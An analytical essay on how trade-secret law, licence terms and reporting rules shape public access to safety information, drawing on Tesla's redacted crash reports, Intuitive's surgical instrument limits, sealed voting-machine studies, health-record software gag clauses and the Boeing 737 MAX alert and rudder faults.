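For decades, courts generally asked whether releasing the information would likely cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps, and a grocers' trade group fought the request. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.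 It did not decide whether information can qualify without that assurance.

Harm still matters under a 2016 amendment, which generally lets an agency withhold a record only if it can foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. The Justice Department's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) summarises how a federal judge applied this test and the confidentiality test to records about Tesla held by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car-safety regulator. To show that the material was private, NHTSA relied on a Tesla engineering director's statement that the company guards it internally and shares it only under non-disclosure agreements. To show harm, the agency sorted the records into dozens of categories and explained what rivals could do with each.

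The requester pointed to leaks and to findings published by enthusiasts who had taken apart their own Teslas. The judge answered that only official disclosure of the same information ends its confidentiality. Similar public data can even strengthen the case for secrecy, since a rival could combine it with the new release. The requester also complained that NHTSA had missed its own deadline of 20 working days for ruling on Tesla's confidentiality claims. But under NHTSA's rules, the material stays confidential until the agency's chief counsel decides, however late that is.

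When the FDA removes trade secrets from device reports, it normally leaves in the description of what happened, so a surgeon reading MAUDE, the agency's public database of these reports, can learn how a stapler failed. But the surgeon usually can't learn how many of those staplers the company sold, because FDA rules treat production and sales figures as confidential.

### Tesla's crash narratives

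Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of impact. These systems steer and brake under the driver's supervision. Tesla sells two, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. It has filed nearly 4,000 reports, about 85% of the industry's total, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). That share alone is weak evidence about safety, because Tesla drivers probably cover more miles with these systems on than other makers' drivers do, and a company whose cars send it crash data automatically will report crashes that another maker might never hear about.

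The public versions of Tesla's reports omit the crash narrative, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's operational design domain (the conditions the maker designed it for). Tesla has redacted 99.9% of its narratives, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs.

The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the missing data. Tesla told the court that rivals could use it to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, The Drive reported. On 25 March 2026 the judge largely sided with Tesla. According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), NHTSA may withhold Tesla's narratives and version data, but it had not justified withholding Tesla's operational design domain data or the information that other manufacturers had reported. The judge also wanted to know more about drivers' privacy before deciding on the exact locations of crashes.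 Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) gives competitive harm as the ground for protecting the narratives and version data.

The judge looked at how Tesla itself customarily treats the information and gave no weight to industry practice, so the openness of Ford and Toyota did not help the Post. Under this approach, a company strengthens its legal claim to secrecy by being consistently secretive. NHTSA's conduct also helped Tesla, because the agency had routinely granted the company's requests and Tesla could reasonably rely on that continuing. The Post had argued that Tesla drivers can already see their own data on a phone or the car's screen, but the judge distinguished these scattered data points from the collected set. That seems right, because a rival can't learn much about a fleet from one owner's phone.

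Tesla was still redacting its safety filings in the autumn of 2026. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), dated 9 March, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked material about eight crashes confidential. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) described two deaths involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla had redacted the reasons. In October, Lambert (2026) reported another redacted filing on a fatal crash in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*. In November, Rivers (2026) found in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public copy of Tesla's answers to 21 NHTSA questions about its new robotaxi contained no information.

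Outsiders can recover a little of the missing information. The reports still give the city, month, road, car model, speed and time of each crash, and Lambert has been matching these to fatal accidents in the local news. This method should work best for deaths, because newspapers cover them. It can't recover the software version, so it can't show whether an update made crashes more common.

The car itself may hold more evidence. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot killed a 22-year-old woman in Key Largo, Florida, and badly injured her boyfriend. Tesla said it did not have key data from the crash. The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker who, according to The Spokesman-Review, had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart and copying their contents. The hacker recovered the data from the car's computer, and in August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible and ordered it to pay about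 $243 million. The recovered data covered one car, and the lawyers obtained it only after a death and a lawsuit by the family.

### What the redactions had been hiding

In May 2026 Tesla removed the redactions from a different set of reports, on the robotaxis it had been testing in Austin, Texas. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* prints the company's account of each crash between July 2025 and March 2026. They can be grouped like this:

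| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 |
| A dog ran into it | 1 |
| The system drove into something stationary | 5 |
| A remote operator drove into something stationary | 2 |
| The car touched a curb after a tyre punctured | 1 |

Only two of the 17 crashes involved an injury, and both injuries were minor, so most of what Tesla had been hiding was mildly favorable to the company. The exceptions were two crashes in which the system got stuck and a remote employee took over and drove the car into a fence or a construction barricade. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that neither car was carrying passengers.

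Each account is a few sentences long, and none describes code, sensors or how the system makes decisions. One reports that a pedicab clipped a Tesla's mirror at a red light, and it is hard to see how a rival engineer could use that information. Waymo and the other robotaxi operators had published such accounts all along.

The episode also fits badly with the unravelling argument, in which companies with good news disclose it because buyers take silence as bad news. Tesla had fairly good news but kept quiet for most of a year. It may have been protecting a general policy of withholding reports, since disclosing the flattering ones would make it harder to withhold the others.

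The seventeen robotaxi crashes don't settle whether the 4,000 driver-assistance reports would reveal trade secrets. With that many reports, each tied to a software version, a competitor could track how Tesla's system improved from one release to the next. But safety researchers want the data for the same purpose, and a careful buyer would too.

### The tenth use of an instrument

The antitrust case over the da Vinci robot centres on a restriction on testing and repair. A counter limits Intuitive's EndoWrist instruments, typically to ten uses. In 2019 Surgical Instrument Service (SIS), a family-run repair firm, began selling hospitals a service that let them use the instruments beyond that limit. Rebotix reset the counter, and SIS inspected and cleaned the instrument and charged 40% less than the price of a new one.

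About six hospitals used the service for about six months. The Ninth Circuit recounted that the instruments performed as expected, with no evidence of harm to patients. Rebotix had tested instruments through 29 uses and a smaller sample past 50, and found no degradation in either.

Then Intuitive wrote to the hospitals. Its sales agreement allows only instruments that it has made or approved, and its licence for each EndoWrist expires with the last permitted use. Intuitive called further use a material breach and warned that it might stop accepting service calls for the robot itself. All the hospitals stopped using the repair service. A hospital that owns a da Vinci can easily replace a repair firm, but it has no other provider if Intuitive stops servicing the robot.

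The letters also cut short the record of how these instruments performed in patients after the tenth use. That record would have been valuable because a bench test with no failures is weak evidence of safety when the sample is small. If none of n instruments fails, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 30 instruments, that is 10%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 instruments with no failures. The Ninth Circuit's opinion does not give the size of Rebotix's sample, but a repair firm is unlikely to have tested thousands. Hospitals could have reached that number through ordinary use.

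### Intuitive's safety case

Intuitive Surgical's *Brief of Appellee* (2025) presents the limit on instrument uses as a matter of engineering. Cables and pulleys small enough for an instrument a few millimetres wide wear out, and early versions barely lasted one or two uses. Intuitive specified a limit in its submission to the FDA, which cleared the instruments on that basis. When Intuitive later wanted to raise the limit, the FDA would not let it rely on internal tests alone and asked for new submissions.

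Intuitive also has a strong complaint about the repair process. Rebotix opened the instrument's housing and replaced the circuit board, and Intuitive says this could shed debris into a patient or cause electric shocks. SIS's own surgical expert called some of the risks "terrifying". Rebotix had applied for FDA clearance in 2014 and received a letter listing 51 deficiencies. In 2017 one of its modified instruments malfunctioned during surgery, and Intuitive says it asked Rebotix three times for evidence of safety and got no reply. SIS told customers that the instruments had been tested, but it did no tests of its own and never had access to Rebotix's full test file.

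That last point weakens Rebotix's results as evidence, because if even the firm selling the service could not read the full file, the hospitals certainly could not. The manufacturer had not tested the eleventh use and the repairer would not share its tests, so hospitals had to choose between the two without seeing any test results for that use.

Other facts count against Intuitive. The Ninth Circuit noted that Intuitive's marketing department set the target number of uses, and that a founding business plan included expected recurring revenue from instruments. The FDA's clearance of a ten-use instrument is evidence that it is safe for ten uses, without showing that an eleventh is dangerous. In 2020 Intuitive raised the limit on some instruments to between 12 and 18 uses. The FDA later cleared modified instruments from Rebotix and another company, and Intuitive then approved them for the da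 Vinci.

Intuitive says it has approved dozens of outside products and never rejected an application. But SIS says that the products approved before 2020 were things like detergents and instrument trays, and that Intuitive approved modified EndoWrists only when settling antitrust suits brought by their makers. Intuitive's president testified that it had no established process for approving outside EndoWrist repairs before November 2022, so a hospital that asked in 2019 how a repairer could win approval would presumably not have got a clear answer.

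No court has decided who is right. The trial in January 2025 ended in judgment for Intuitive after a ruling on what SIS had to prove about the market. On 13 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit found that ruling mistaken, reversed the judgment and sent the case back. Several outside groups had filed briefs arguing that the controls protect patients, but the judges expressly took no view on this because neither party had raised it in the appeal. The jury had heard little about the FDA because the trial judge excluded most of that evidence at SIS's request. Intuitive says it would ask the court to admit the evidence at a retrial.

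Intuitive says it has used similar contract terms from its earliest days, when it was struggling to persuade hospitals to buy a robot at all, so dominance did not create the term. But in a market with several robots, a hospital could have tested whether the company would enforce the term, or at least asked a competing vendor for better terms next time. Intuitive's own expert agreed that it was the only seller of such robots in the United States from 1999 to about 2018.

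The contract did not stop Rebotix from testing instruments on a bench, because Rebotix was not the customer. It did prevent their use in surgery, which a company can have good reasons to forbid.

### Counties that own machines they may not test

Sequoia, then one of the large voting-machine vendors, cited licence terms to stop an outside test of its machines. In the New Jersey presidential primary of February 2008, officials in Union County noticed that the party turnout figures on some Sequoia machines did not match the votes. The county planned to send one or more of the machines to Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University. Sequoia wrote to Felten that this would violate the county's licence and that it had hired lawyers to stop any "non-compliant analysis". The county dropped the plan, so no court ruled on whether the licence barred the test.

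Voters sued to challenge New Jersey's use of its voting machines, and the judge let a team led by Andrew Appel of Princeton study the machines and their source code. In October 2008 the team reported that someone could replace the chip that counts the votes in about seven minutes. In 2007 Appel had also bought five surplus machines of the same model from a North Carolina county for $82 in total. Because he had signed no licence, he had more freedom to take them apart than the county that had bought them at full price.

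Copyright law used to be a further obstacle, because it forbids people to bypass digital locks on software. Since 2016 an exemption has covered good-faith security research, including on voting machines, but a county that has agreed to a licence is still bound by its terms. Hackers have tested second-hand voting machines every summer since 2017 at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas. ES&S has objected to these events, arguing that they expose equipment to anonymous hackers without the locks, seals and poll workers that protect it in an election. The objection has some merit, because a flaw that takes an hour alone with a machine to exploit is less alarming than one a voter could exploit in the booth, but officials need to know about both.

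Vendors prefer tests that they arrange. In 2020 ES&S announced that hackers working through the security company Synack would test its newest electronic pollbook. Synack vets its testers but generally does not publish their names. Such a test can find flaws and get them fixed, but outsiders cannot ask an unnamed tester what the rules excluded or whether the vendor agreed with the findings.

### The sealed Georgia report

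Voters and an advocacy group sued over Georgia's Dominion touchscreens, which print a ballot with a barcode that scanners count but voters cannot read. Judge Amy Totenberg allowed the plaintiffs' expert, J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan, to examine one of the machines, but kept his findings under seal. In July 2021 he reported that an attacker could change the votes in the barcode while the readable text stayed correct. The attacker might do this with brief physical access to a machine, or by infecting the computer that prepares ballots for all the machines in a county.

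Judge Totenberg sealed Halderman's report because it could help an attacker. In June 2022 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published an advisory that described nine flaws in general terms and recommended precautions. CISA had no evidence that anybody had exploited them in an election. The report itself became public only in June 2023, with some passages removed.

Dominion had meanwhile paid MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, to assess the attacks. MITRE judged them "operationally infeasible", on the stated assumption that access to the hardware and software was strictly and effectively controlled. That assumption had already failed in Georgia, where people working with allies of Donald Trump copied the state's election software in rural Coffee County in January 2021. More than two dozen computer scientists and security experts asked MITRE to withdraw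 its report.

MITRE and Halderman disagreed less about the flaws than about whether anyone could get close enough to exploit them. Voters could have judged the risk of access for themselves, because it depends on locks, seals and the conduct of local officials, but while the reports were sealed they could not see that the dispute was mainly about this. The vendor had the most to lose from Halderman's findings, and it chose and funded MITRE to respond to them, though this does not prove that MITRE was wrong.

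Sealing the report improved safety less than it might have. Dominion produced updated software, but Georgia decided not to install it before the 2024 election, saying the job was too large to do in time. So for nearly two years the report stayed secret while Georgia kept using machines with the flaws it described. In March 2025 Judge Totenberg dismissed the lawsuit because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and no court ever ruled on whether the machines were secure enough.

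### Security, investment or reputation

A rough way to test a claim of secrecy is to ask who could do something with the information and what they would do.

| Information | Who could use it | What secrecy protects |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and chip designs | Rivals who want to copy them, attackers looking for flaws | Investment and security |
| Exact steps for exploiting an unrepaired flaw | Attackers | Security, until the repair |
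| Crashes sorted by software version | Rivals tracking progress, buyers comparing safety | Some investment, mostly reputation |
| What happened in one crash | Buyers, regulators, injured people's lawyers | Reputation |

In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington drew a similar line in a case about military inspectors' findings of quality faults at the helicopter maker Sikorsky and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney. The companies feared that competitors would use the findings to discredit them with customers. The court held that Exemption 4 does not protect companies against that kind of harm, but it found that the government had not properly considered whether the documents would reveal how the companies controlled manufacturing quality. The ruling applied the older test of competitive harm, and it is unclear how much of it still holds after *Argus Leader*.

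Tesla's argument about "efficacy" has the same problem. A rival that learns how well Tesla's system works can use the knowledge in its advertising or its engineering. Only the engineering use resembles stealing an investment, and a rival would learn little about engineering from a report that a car crossed a median. The version data are a harder case. As a compromise, NHTSA could publish crash counts for each major software release after a delay of a year or so. By then the counts would have lost most of their value to competitors but could still show whether a release was dangerous.

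A better argument for secrecy is that companies may report less if they expect publication. The judge in the Post's case treated this as part of the harm an agency has to show. The argument is persuasive for voluntary reports, such as those from doctors and county clerks. It is weaker when reporting is mandatory, as NHTSA requires of carmakers. It is weaker still because Ford, Honda and Toyota keep reporting with their narratives open to the public. Publication could still affect borderline cases, where the company decides whether a crash meets the reporting threshold.

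Secrecy about a security flaw can end once the flaw is repaired. Security researchers commonly give a vendor about 90 days before they publish. A court could similarly seal a report like Halderman's for a fixed period and require the vendor or the state to justify any extension. An open-ended seal removes one reason to repair the flaw quickly.

### Lifting the gag on health-record software

The United States has tried to remedy such contract terms in hospital records software. A handful of vendors supply this software, and a confusing screen can lead a doctor to order the wrong drug or dose. For years many contracts restricted what customers could say publicly about such faults, often by treating screenshots as the vendor's confidential property. A doctor who found a dangerous display could describe it to the vendor, but showing it to doctors elsewhere risked putting the hospital in breach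 of contract. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, criticised these clauses in 2011. In 2015 Politico obtained contracts from several of the biggest vendors and found that most contained them.

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, a vendor that wants to keep its federal certification may not restrict communication about its software's usability or security, users' experiences with it, or several related subjects. The detailed rule, issued in 2020, bars vendors from placing any restriction on reports of patient harm and hazards made to government agencies, accreditation bodies and patient-safety organisations. For other communications, vendors may still protect source code and other parts that users never see, forbid doctored screenshots, and restrict what people say about versions still in development. Vendors also had to tell existing customers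 that they would no longer enforce the old clauses.

Certification gives vendors a reason to follow the rule, because hospitals that do not use certified software lose part of their Medicare payments. A vendor that insisted on its gag clause would risk losing most of its customers.

The gag clauses lost their legal force, but the effect on safety is much less clear, because nobody could count the warnings they had suppressed. Hospitals also have other reasons to stay quiet, such as fear of lawsuits and the need to stay on good terms with the company that will fix the fault. If the clauses were the main obstacle to reporting, the number of published screenshots of dangerous displays should have risen noticeably once vendors had to stop enforcing them. Researchers could check this by counting such screenshots in medical journals and safety bulletins before and after 2021.

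The method would carry over to other products fairly easily. The Election Assistance Commission could certify voting systems only if their licences let counties have their own machines tested and publish the results. The FDA has no similar power over sales contracts, and rules for surgical instruments would have to distinguish testing an instrument on a bench from reusing it in a patient. AI companies' terms for outside testers raise the same question, but there is no certification scheme that could impose such a condition.

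## Independent investigation: aircraft makers and avionics suppliers

Aircraft makers guard trade secrets and sign customers to long contracts, much as other vendors do. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, and many parts on them have only one approved maker. An airline that has bought a fleet of 737s and trained its pilots on them can't leave Boeing over one bad part. Yet the public record of aircraft failures is one of the fullest of any industry, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that having few sellers and captive customers is enough to keep failures hidden.

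A defender of the claim can reply that the law makes failures public against the vendors' wishes. If so, information should be missing mainly where the law lets the vendor decide whether to disclose it. Two faults on the Boeing 737, both involving equipment from what is now Collins Aerospace, allow a rough check.

### Who reports, who reads and what comes out

| Route | Who files | Who reads | What the public sees |
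|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' defect reports | Holders of design approvals, such as Boeing | FAA certification engineers | Usually nothing, unless the FAA issues an order or warning |
| Service difficulty reports | Airlines and repair stations | FAA | A searchable database |
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics | NASA's analysts | A searchable database of selected reports, without names |
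| Accident investigation | Airlines notify the investigators, who collect the evidence | NTSB or its foreign counterpart | Preliminary and final reports, often with much of the evidence |

A design approval is the FAA's acceptance of an aircraft or part design. Section 21.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, as reprinted by ARSA (2023), a trade group for aircraft repair firms, requires the holder to report any failure that "it determines" has led to one of a list of dangerous occurrences. The list includes fires, engine failures and flight control faults that interfere with normal control. The holder must also report defects that could lead to one of these occurrences. The official edition from GPO (2014), the US government's printer, exempts failures that the company attributes to improper maintenance or use, and those that someone else has already reported. It also exempts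 foreign manufacturers such as Airbus, which answers to the European regulator.

An aircraft maker has 24 hours to report and a medical device maker has 30 days, but the device maker's clock starts when any employee learns of the event, while the aircraft maker's starts only when the company has reached a conclusion. FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements* describes the same sequence, in which the company investigates an event, determines whether it needs reporting, and then reports it. A company that decides a fault is harmless has nothing to file. On paper, then, aviation rules require less of manufacturers than medical device rules do, and the reports that make aviation's record so full must come mostly from other people.

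Airlines supply much of the evidence about aircraft failures. *AC 21-9B* (2010), the FAA's guidance to manufacturers, points to separate reporting rules for airlines, charter operators and repair stations. An airline generally has 96 hours to report a long list of failures, plus anything else it believes may endanger an aircraft. The FAA puts these reports in a public database, so a bad part can enter the record without its maker doing anything. US airlines also tell the Transportation Department how many flights they make with each type of aircraft, and the department publishes the figures. Outsiders can therefore calculate reports per flight, though some airlines report more readily than others.

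NASA's incident reporting system originated with a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA set up a reporting scheme after the crash, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the scheme in 1976.

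NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes phone the person who sent it, and remove the names before publishing. They also alert the FAA and manufacturers to hazards. The FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will normally waive the penalty for a person who reported it to NASA within ten days, if the violation was inadvertent and the person has had a clean record for the past five years.

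This bargain attracts more reports of pilots' own mistakes than of bad parts, and nobody knows what share of either gets reported. But it lets staff criticise a manufacturer without going through the company. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, an American captain told NASA that the aircraft's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Journalists found this and several other complaints about the MAX in the database the following March, after a second crash.

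Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, issued by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets the rules for investigating crashes. The country where an accident happens investigates it through a body independent of its aviation regulator, because the regulator approved the design and may have made mistakes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board has been separate from the Transportation Department, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration, since 1975. The countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can each send a representative, usually with advisers from the companies concerned. The investigating country should publish its final report within a year if possible.

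IATA, the airlines' trade association, has complained that fewer than half of the accidents from 2018 to 2022 led to reports that met international rules. But the system does let the public see when investigators disagree. When Ethiopia's 2022 report on the second MAX crash left out some of the NTSB's comments, the NTSB published them itself. It agreed that Boeing's software had forced the nose down, but thought that the crew's actions had also contributed and that a bird had probably broken the sensor. Because both versions are public, readers can compare them, and might discount the NTSB's comments because Boeing had advised the American delegation.

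### Manufacturers inside the investigation

The NTSB has only about 400 staff, who cannot be experts in every system on every aircraft, so it invites organisations whose people or products were involved to join an investigation as parties. The FAA is the only organisation entitled to party status. Parties lend engineers to working groups, see the facts as they emerge and can propose findings, but they take no part in the board's analysis or its vote on the probable cause. The board does not admit lawyers, insurers or anyone acting for claimants.

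The arrangement gives investigators drawings, test rigs and people who understand them. It also lets a manufacturer start fixing a fault as soon as its own engineers see it. The manufacturer has some legal protection too, since nobody can use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although claimants can use the facts investigators collected.

A 1999 review by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, commissioned by the NTSB, raised the criticism that the companies best able to help investigators are often the ones that victims will sue. A manufacturer learns the facts early and can steer investigators away from an explanation that reflects badly on it, while the passengers' families have no engineer taking part.

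After a USAir 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, Boeing was a party to the investigation and argued that the evidence did not establish a rudder malfunction. Boeing had access to the investigation for more than four years, but in 1999 the NTSB concluded that a valve had most likely jammed and moved the rudder in the opposite direction from what the pilots commanded. This counts against the idea that parties control the outcome, though it is only one case, and nobody can count the investigations in which a party's influence went unnoticed.

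The NTSB has limited power to punish a party to an investigation. In June 2024 a Boeing executive told reporters details of the investigation into a panel that had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX that January. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information the board was producing, but it still needed Boeing's records. Some of those records did not exist. Boeing could find no paperwork for the factory work in which its staff had removed the panel, and even a fully independent investigator can't review records that the manufacturer never made.

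### The alert that could not appear

The angle of attack is the angle between a wing and the oncoming air, and a wing stalls if the angle gets too steep. The 737 MAX has a sensor on each side of its nose to measure this angle. Boeing intended the plane to have, as a standard feature, a message on the pilots' displays whenever the two sensors disagreed.

Rockwell Collins supplied the 737 MAX's main displays. The software delivered to Boeing tied the angle-of-attack (AOA) disagree alert to a separate indicator that shows the angle itself, according to AirlineRatings' *Boeing knew of 737 MAX indicator problem in 2017*. Boeing sold the indicator as an extra, and only about a fifth of buyers had paid for it. Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn't Work* (2019) reported that the other 80%, including the two airlines that later lost aircraft, had no alert.

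Boeing's engineers found the mistake in 2017, several months after the first deliveries. The company decided the alert was not necessary for safe operation and did not tell the airlines or the FAA. A House committee later found that Boeing had planned to delay the repair until 2020, when it expected to introduce the larger MAX 10.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. One faulty sensor had led the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software most pilots had never heard of, to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing told the FAA about the missing alert after this accident, according to the company's statement in ASDNews (2019). A Boeing safety review board concluded in December 2018 that the missing alert was not a safety issue. Airlines seem to have had their first hint from a bulletin eight days after the crash, which mentioned in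 passing that the alert worked only with the optional indicator.

A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. On 29 April, Boeing said publicly that the alert had not been "activated as intended" (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing says pilot alert on 737 Max was 'not activated as intended'*, 2019). It did not admit until 5 May that it had known this since 2017.

Boeing argued in its defence, in *737 MAX Updates* (2019), that its checklists and training relied on other instruments and never on this alert. The FAA also rated the risk as low, but said that earlier notice from Boeing would have reduced confusion. Boeing's defence has some merit, because the alert would not have stopped the software from pushing the nose down.

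Indonesia's investigators nevertheless listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, which killed everyone on board. The previous night, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor and landed safely. Because the alert never appeared, that crew could not report it, and the mechanics did not have it to help them find the sensor.

Outsiders could hardly have found the mistake, because pilots notice an alert that goes off for no reason but not one that would fail to light up in an emergency. Almost no outsiders therefore knew about the fault, even though expert customers were flying hundreds of the aircraft. AirlineRatings pointed to a report that Boeing had also not told Southwest, the MAX's biggest customer.

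Section 21.3 probably did not require Boeing to report the fault. Its list covers the failure of more than one airspeed, altitude or attitude instrument but not a missing alert, and Boeing had also determined that the fault was harmless. The FAA later told Congress that the alert had to work on every MAX once it was part of the approved design. Boeing had therefore been delivering aircraft that did not match that design, a separate breach that an outsider could have found only by testing the alert.

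### A rudder part the airline did not know it had

On 6 February 2024, a United Airlines 737 MAX from Nassau landed at Newark with rudder pedals that would not move. The rudder, a movable panel on the tail, keeps the aircraft straight on the runway, so the captain steered with the nose wheel instead. About 30 seconds after touchdown, the crew pushed hard on the pedals again, and they moved and then worked normally. Nobody was hurt. According to the NTSB's *Mitigate Safety Concerns Involving Boeing 737 Airplanes* (2024), the captain had seen an earlier maintenance note about stuck pedals on the same aircraft but thought mechanics had dealt with it.

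United took the aircraft on a test flight three days later, and the pedals stuck again. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* records that the board learned of the problem only after this flight, although airlines are supposed to notify it immediately of flight control failures. Mechanics found nothing obviously wrong but removed several parts as a precaution, including a Collins actuator, a small motor that moves the rudder during automatic landings in thick fog.

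Investigators and the parties met at Collins's plant in Iowa and chilled the actuator for an hour. Turning its arm had taken 2.8 inch-pounds of torque at room temperature, and it took 520 after the chilling. Collins later found that it had fitted a bearing backwards, which let moisture reach the mechanism and freeze there. Of three other actuators put through the same cold test, one failed badly and another slightly. The third, from another United aircraft, passed even though its bearing was also backwards, because no water had got in. The mistake did not always cause a jam, which may be why it took so long to discover.

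| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| From February 2017 | Collins builds actuators with the bearing the wrong way round |
| 2019 | Two foreign airlines have similar rudder incidents |
| 6 February 2024 | The pedals stick at Newark |
| 12 August 2024 | Collins tells Boeing that 353 actuators are affected |
| 23 August 2024 | Boeing tells airlines |
| 26 September 2024 | The NTSB issues urgent recommendations |
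| 7 October 2024 | The FAA warns airlines |

United did not use the fog-landing function and had not ordered the part. Boeing had first configured nine of the aircraft for another airline, and when they went to United instead, the actuators were disconnected electrically but remained attached to the rudder. *NTSB slams FAA, Boeing on possible rudder failure* (Gates, 2024) attributes this account to a footnote in the NTSB's report. A November 2022 Boeing service bulletin had covered the electrical change, so United had some paperwork, but the NTSB found that the airline was generally unaware that the part was there.

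The instructions in Boeing's handbook also worried the investigators. They told pilots to overpower a jammed rudder with as much force as they could, both pilots together if necessary. Boeing calculated that freeing this actuator would take about 87 pounds of force on the pedals, and a rudder that suddenly came loose under that pressure could swing the aircraft off the runway. The captain at Newark had held back for this reason. Gates judged the jam far less dangerous than the rudder failures of the 1990s because the rudder froze in its neutral position, but a pilot would still need the rudder in a strong crosswind or if an engine failed.

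The FAA first responded that United was the only US airline affected and that it believed the suspect parts were no longer in use, according to Associated Press' *Safety board says pedals pilots use to steer Boeing Max jets* (2024). The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to the FAA's head that this was incorrect. According to her letter (NTSB, 2024), 73 of the 353 actuators had never been installed in an aircraft, but 271 might be flying with at least 40 foreign airlines. The remaining nine match United's. Collins had also sent 75 directly to airlines. Homendy was disappointed that the FAA had taken no urgent action in the six months since the preliminary report, and called Boeing's failure to inform United unacceptable.

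Boeing said it had informed affected operators in August and would make sure crews had appropriate guidance, according to *NTSB issues urgent safety recommendations on Boeing 737 rudder after Newark incident* (2024). It declined to answer questions about Homendy's letter. The FAA said its review board had met and that the agency would hold a call with foreign regulators and run more simulator tests. A week after the letter, the FAA issued *Potential for Jammed or Restricted Rudder on Boeing Model 737 Series Airplanes*, the alert described in Bloomberg's *FAA issues safety alert on Boeing 737 rudder issue after NTSB rebuke* (2024). The alert told airlines to warn their pilots and suggested a way to test the part on approach. It had no legal force and did not order anyone to remove an actuator. Japan's All Nippon Airways began removing the actuators from its planes.

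Nothing in these findings suggests that Collins knew about the backwards bearings before its 2024 review, so it does not appear to have hidden a known defect. The 2019 incidents are more troubling. Fortune (2024) reported that a Boeing spokesman mentioned them in March 2024, while Homendy wrote that the FAA learned of them only after the NTSB opened its investigation. Boeing was probably the only party able to connect two incidents at foreign airlines with one at Newark. The years in which nobody made that connection matter more than the eleven days it took to pass on Collins's warning.

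### A software fault in 2026

Boeing handled a later fault differently. In August 2026 it sent 737 operators a bulletin about updates to the flight management computer, which guides the aircraft along its programmed route. Johnsson (2026) explains in *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn't a safety hazard* that if a pilot changes the route after abandoning a landing, the autopilot can drop out of the mode that controls climb and descent and fall back on simpler automation.

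Airlines refused to use the new software, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing*, and Boeing went back to an older version to keep delivering aircraft. The FAA held up certification of the MAX 10 while it looked into the fault. On 2 October its review board decided the fault was not a safety concern, because pilots keep full control and can see from the displays what has happened. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*, reported that Boeing was working on a permanent change and had given airlines interim procedures. The FAA also promised a bulletin to US airlines and foreign regulators.

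In 2017 Boeing judged a software fault harmless and told nobody outside the company, but in 2026 it told its customers about a fault that the FAA also came to consider harmless. The crashes and the scrutiny that followed probably made Boeing more careful, but the 2026 fault was also harder to keep quiet, since any pilot who encountered it would see the mode change. Other work on the 737's controls continues. Airways' *FAA Orders Repeat Flight-Control Tests on Select Boeing 737NGs* reports that a recent order covers 300 US aircraft. Boeing had linked only 25 US-registered aircraft to the faulty Collins actuators, so the order must mainly concern something else.

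### What comes from law and what from the market

Most of this system would survive if Boeing were the only aircraft maker in the world. Airlines would still have to report failures and carry flight recorders, NASA would still protect mechanics who submitted reports, and the NTSB would still publish its findings. Competition did not create these channels. In 1974 the United States had many rival airlines and three makers of large airliners, yet United's warning did not reach TWA.

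A second supplier of a part allows comparisons, as with the two makes of airspeed probe after the loss of Air France 447, and can help with repairs. Collins was to supply the replacements for its own faulty actuators. United could remove the part, but an airline that relied on landing in thick fog had to wait for Collins or give up those landings. This is a drawback of sole sourcing, though it affects repairs more than reporting.

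The market matters more on the buyers' side. Airlines employ engineers and test pilots, and they own the data their aircraft record. Many download it routinely to look for problems, and US airlines pool much of it in a programme that MITRE runs with the FAA, though the pooled data isn't public. United could reproduce its fault in the air, and JetBlue could read the flight data after the A320 computer fault, whereas few hospitals could do the same with a surgical robot. Airlines can also refuse a software update, as they did in 2026, without replacing the aircraft.

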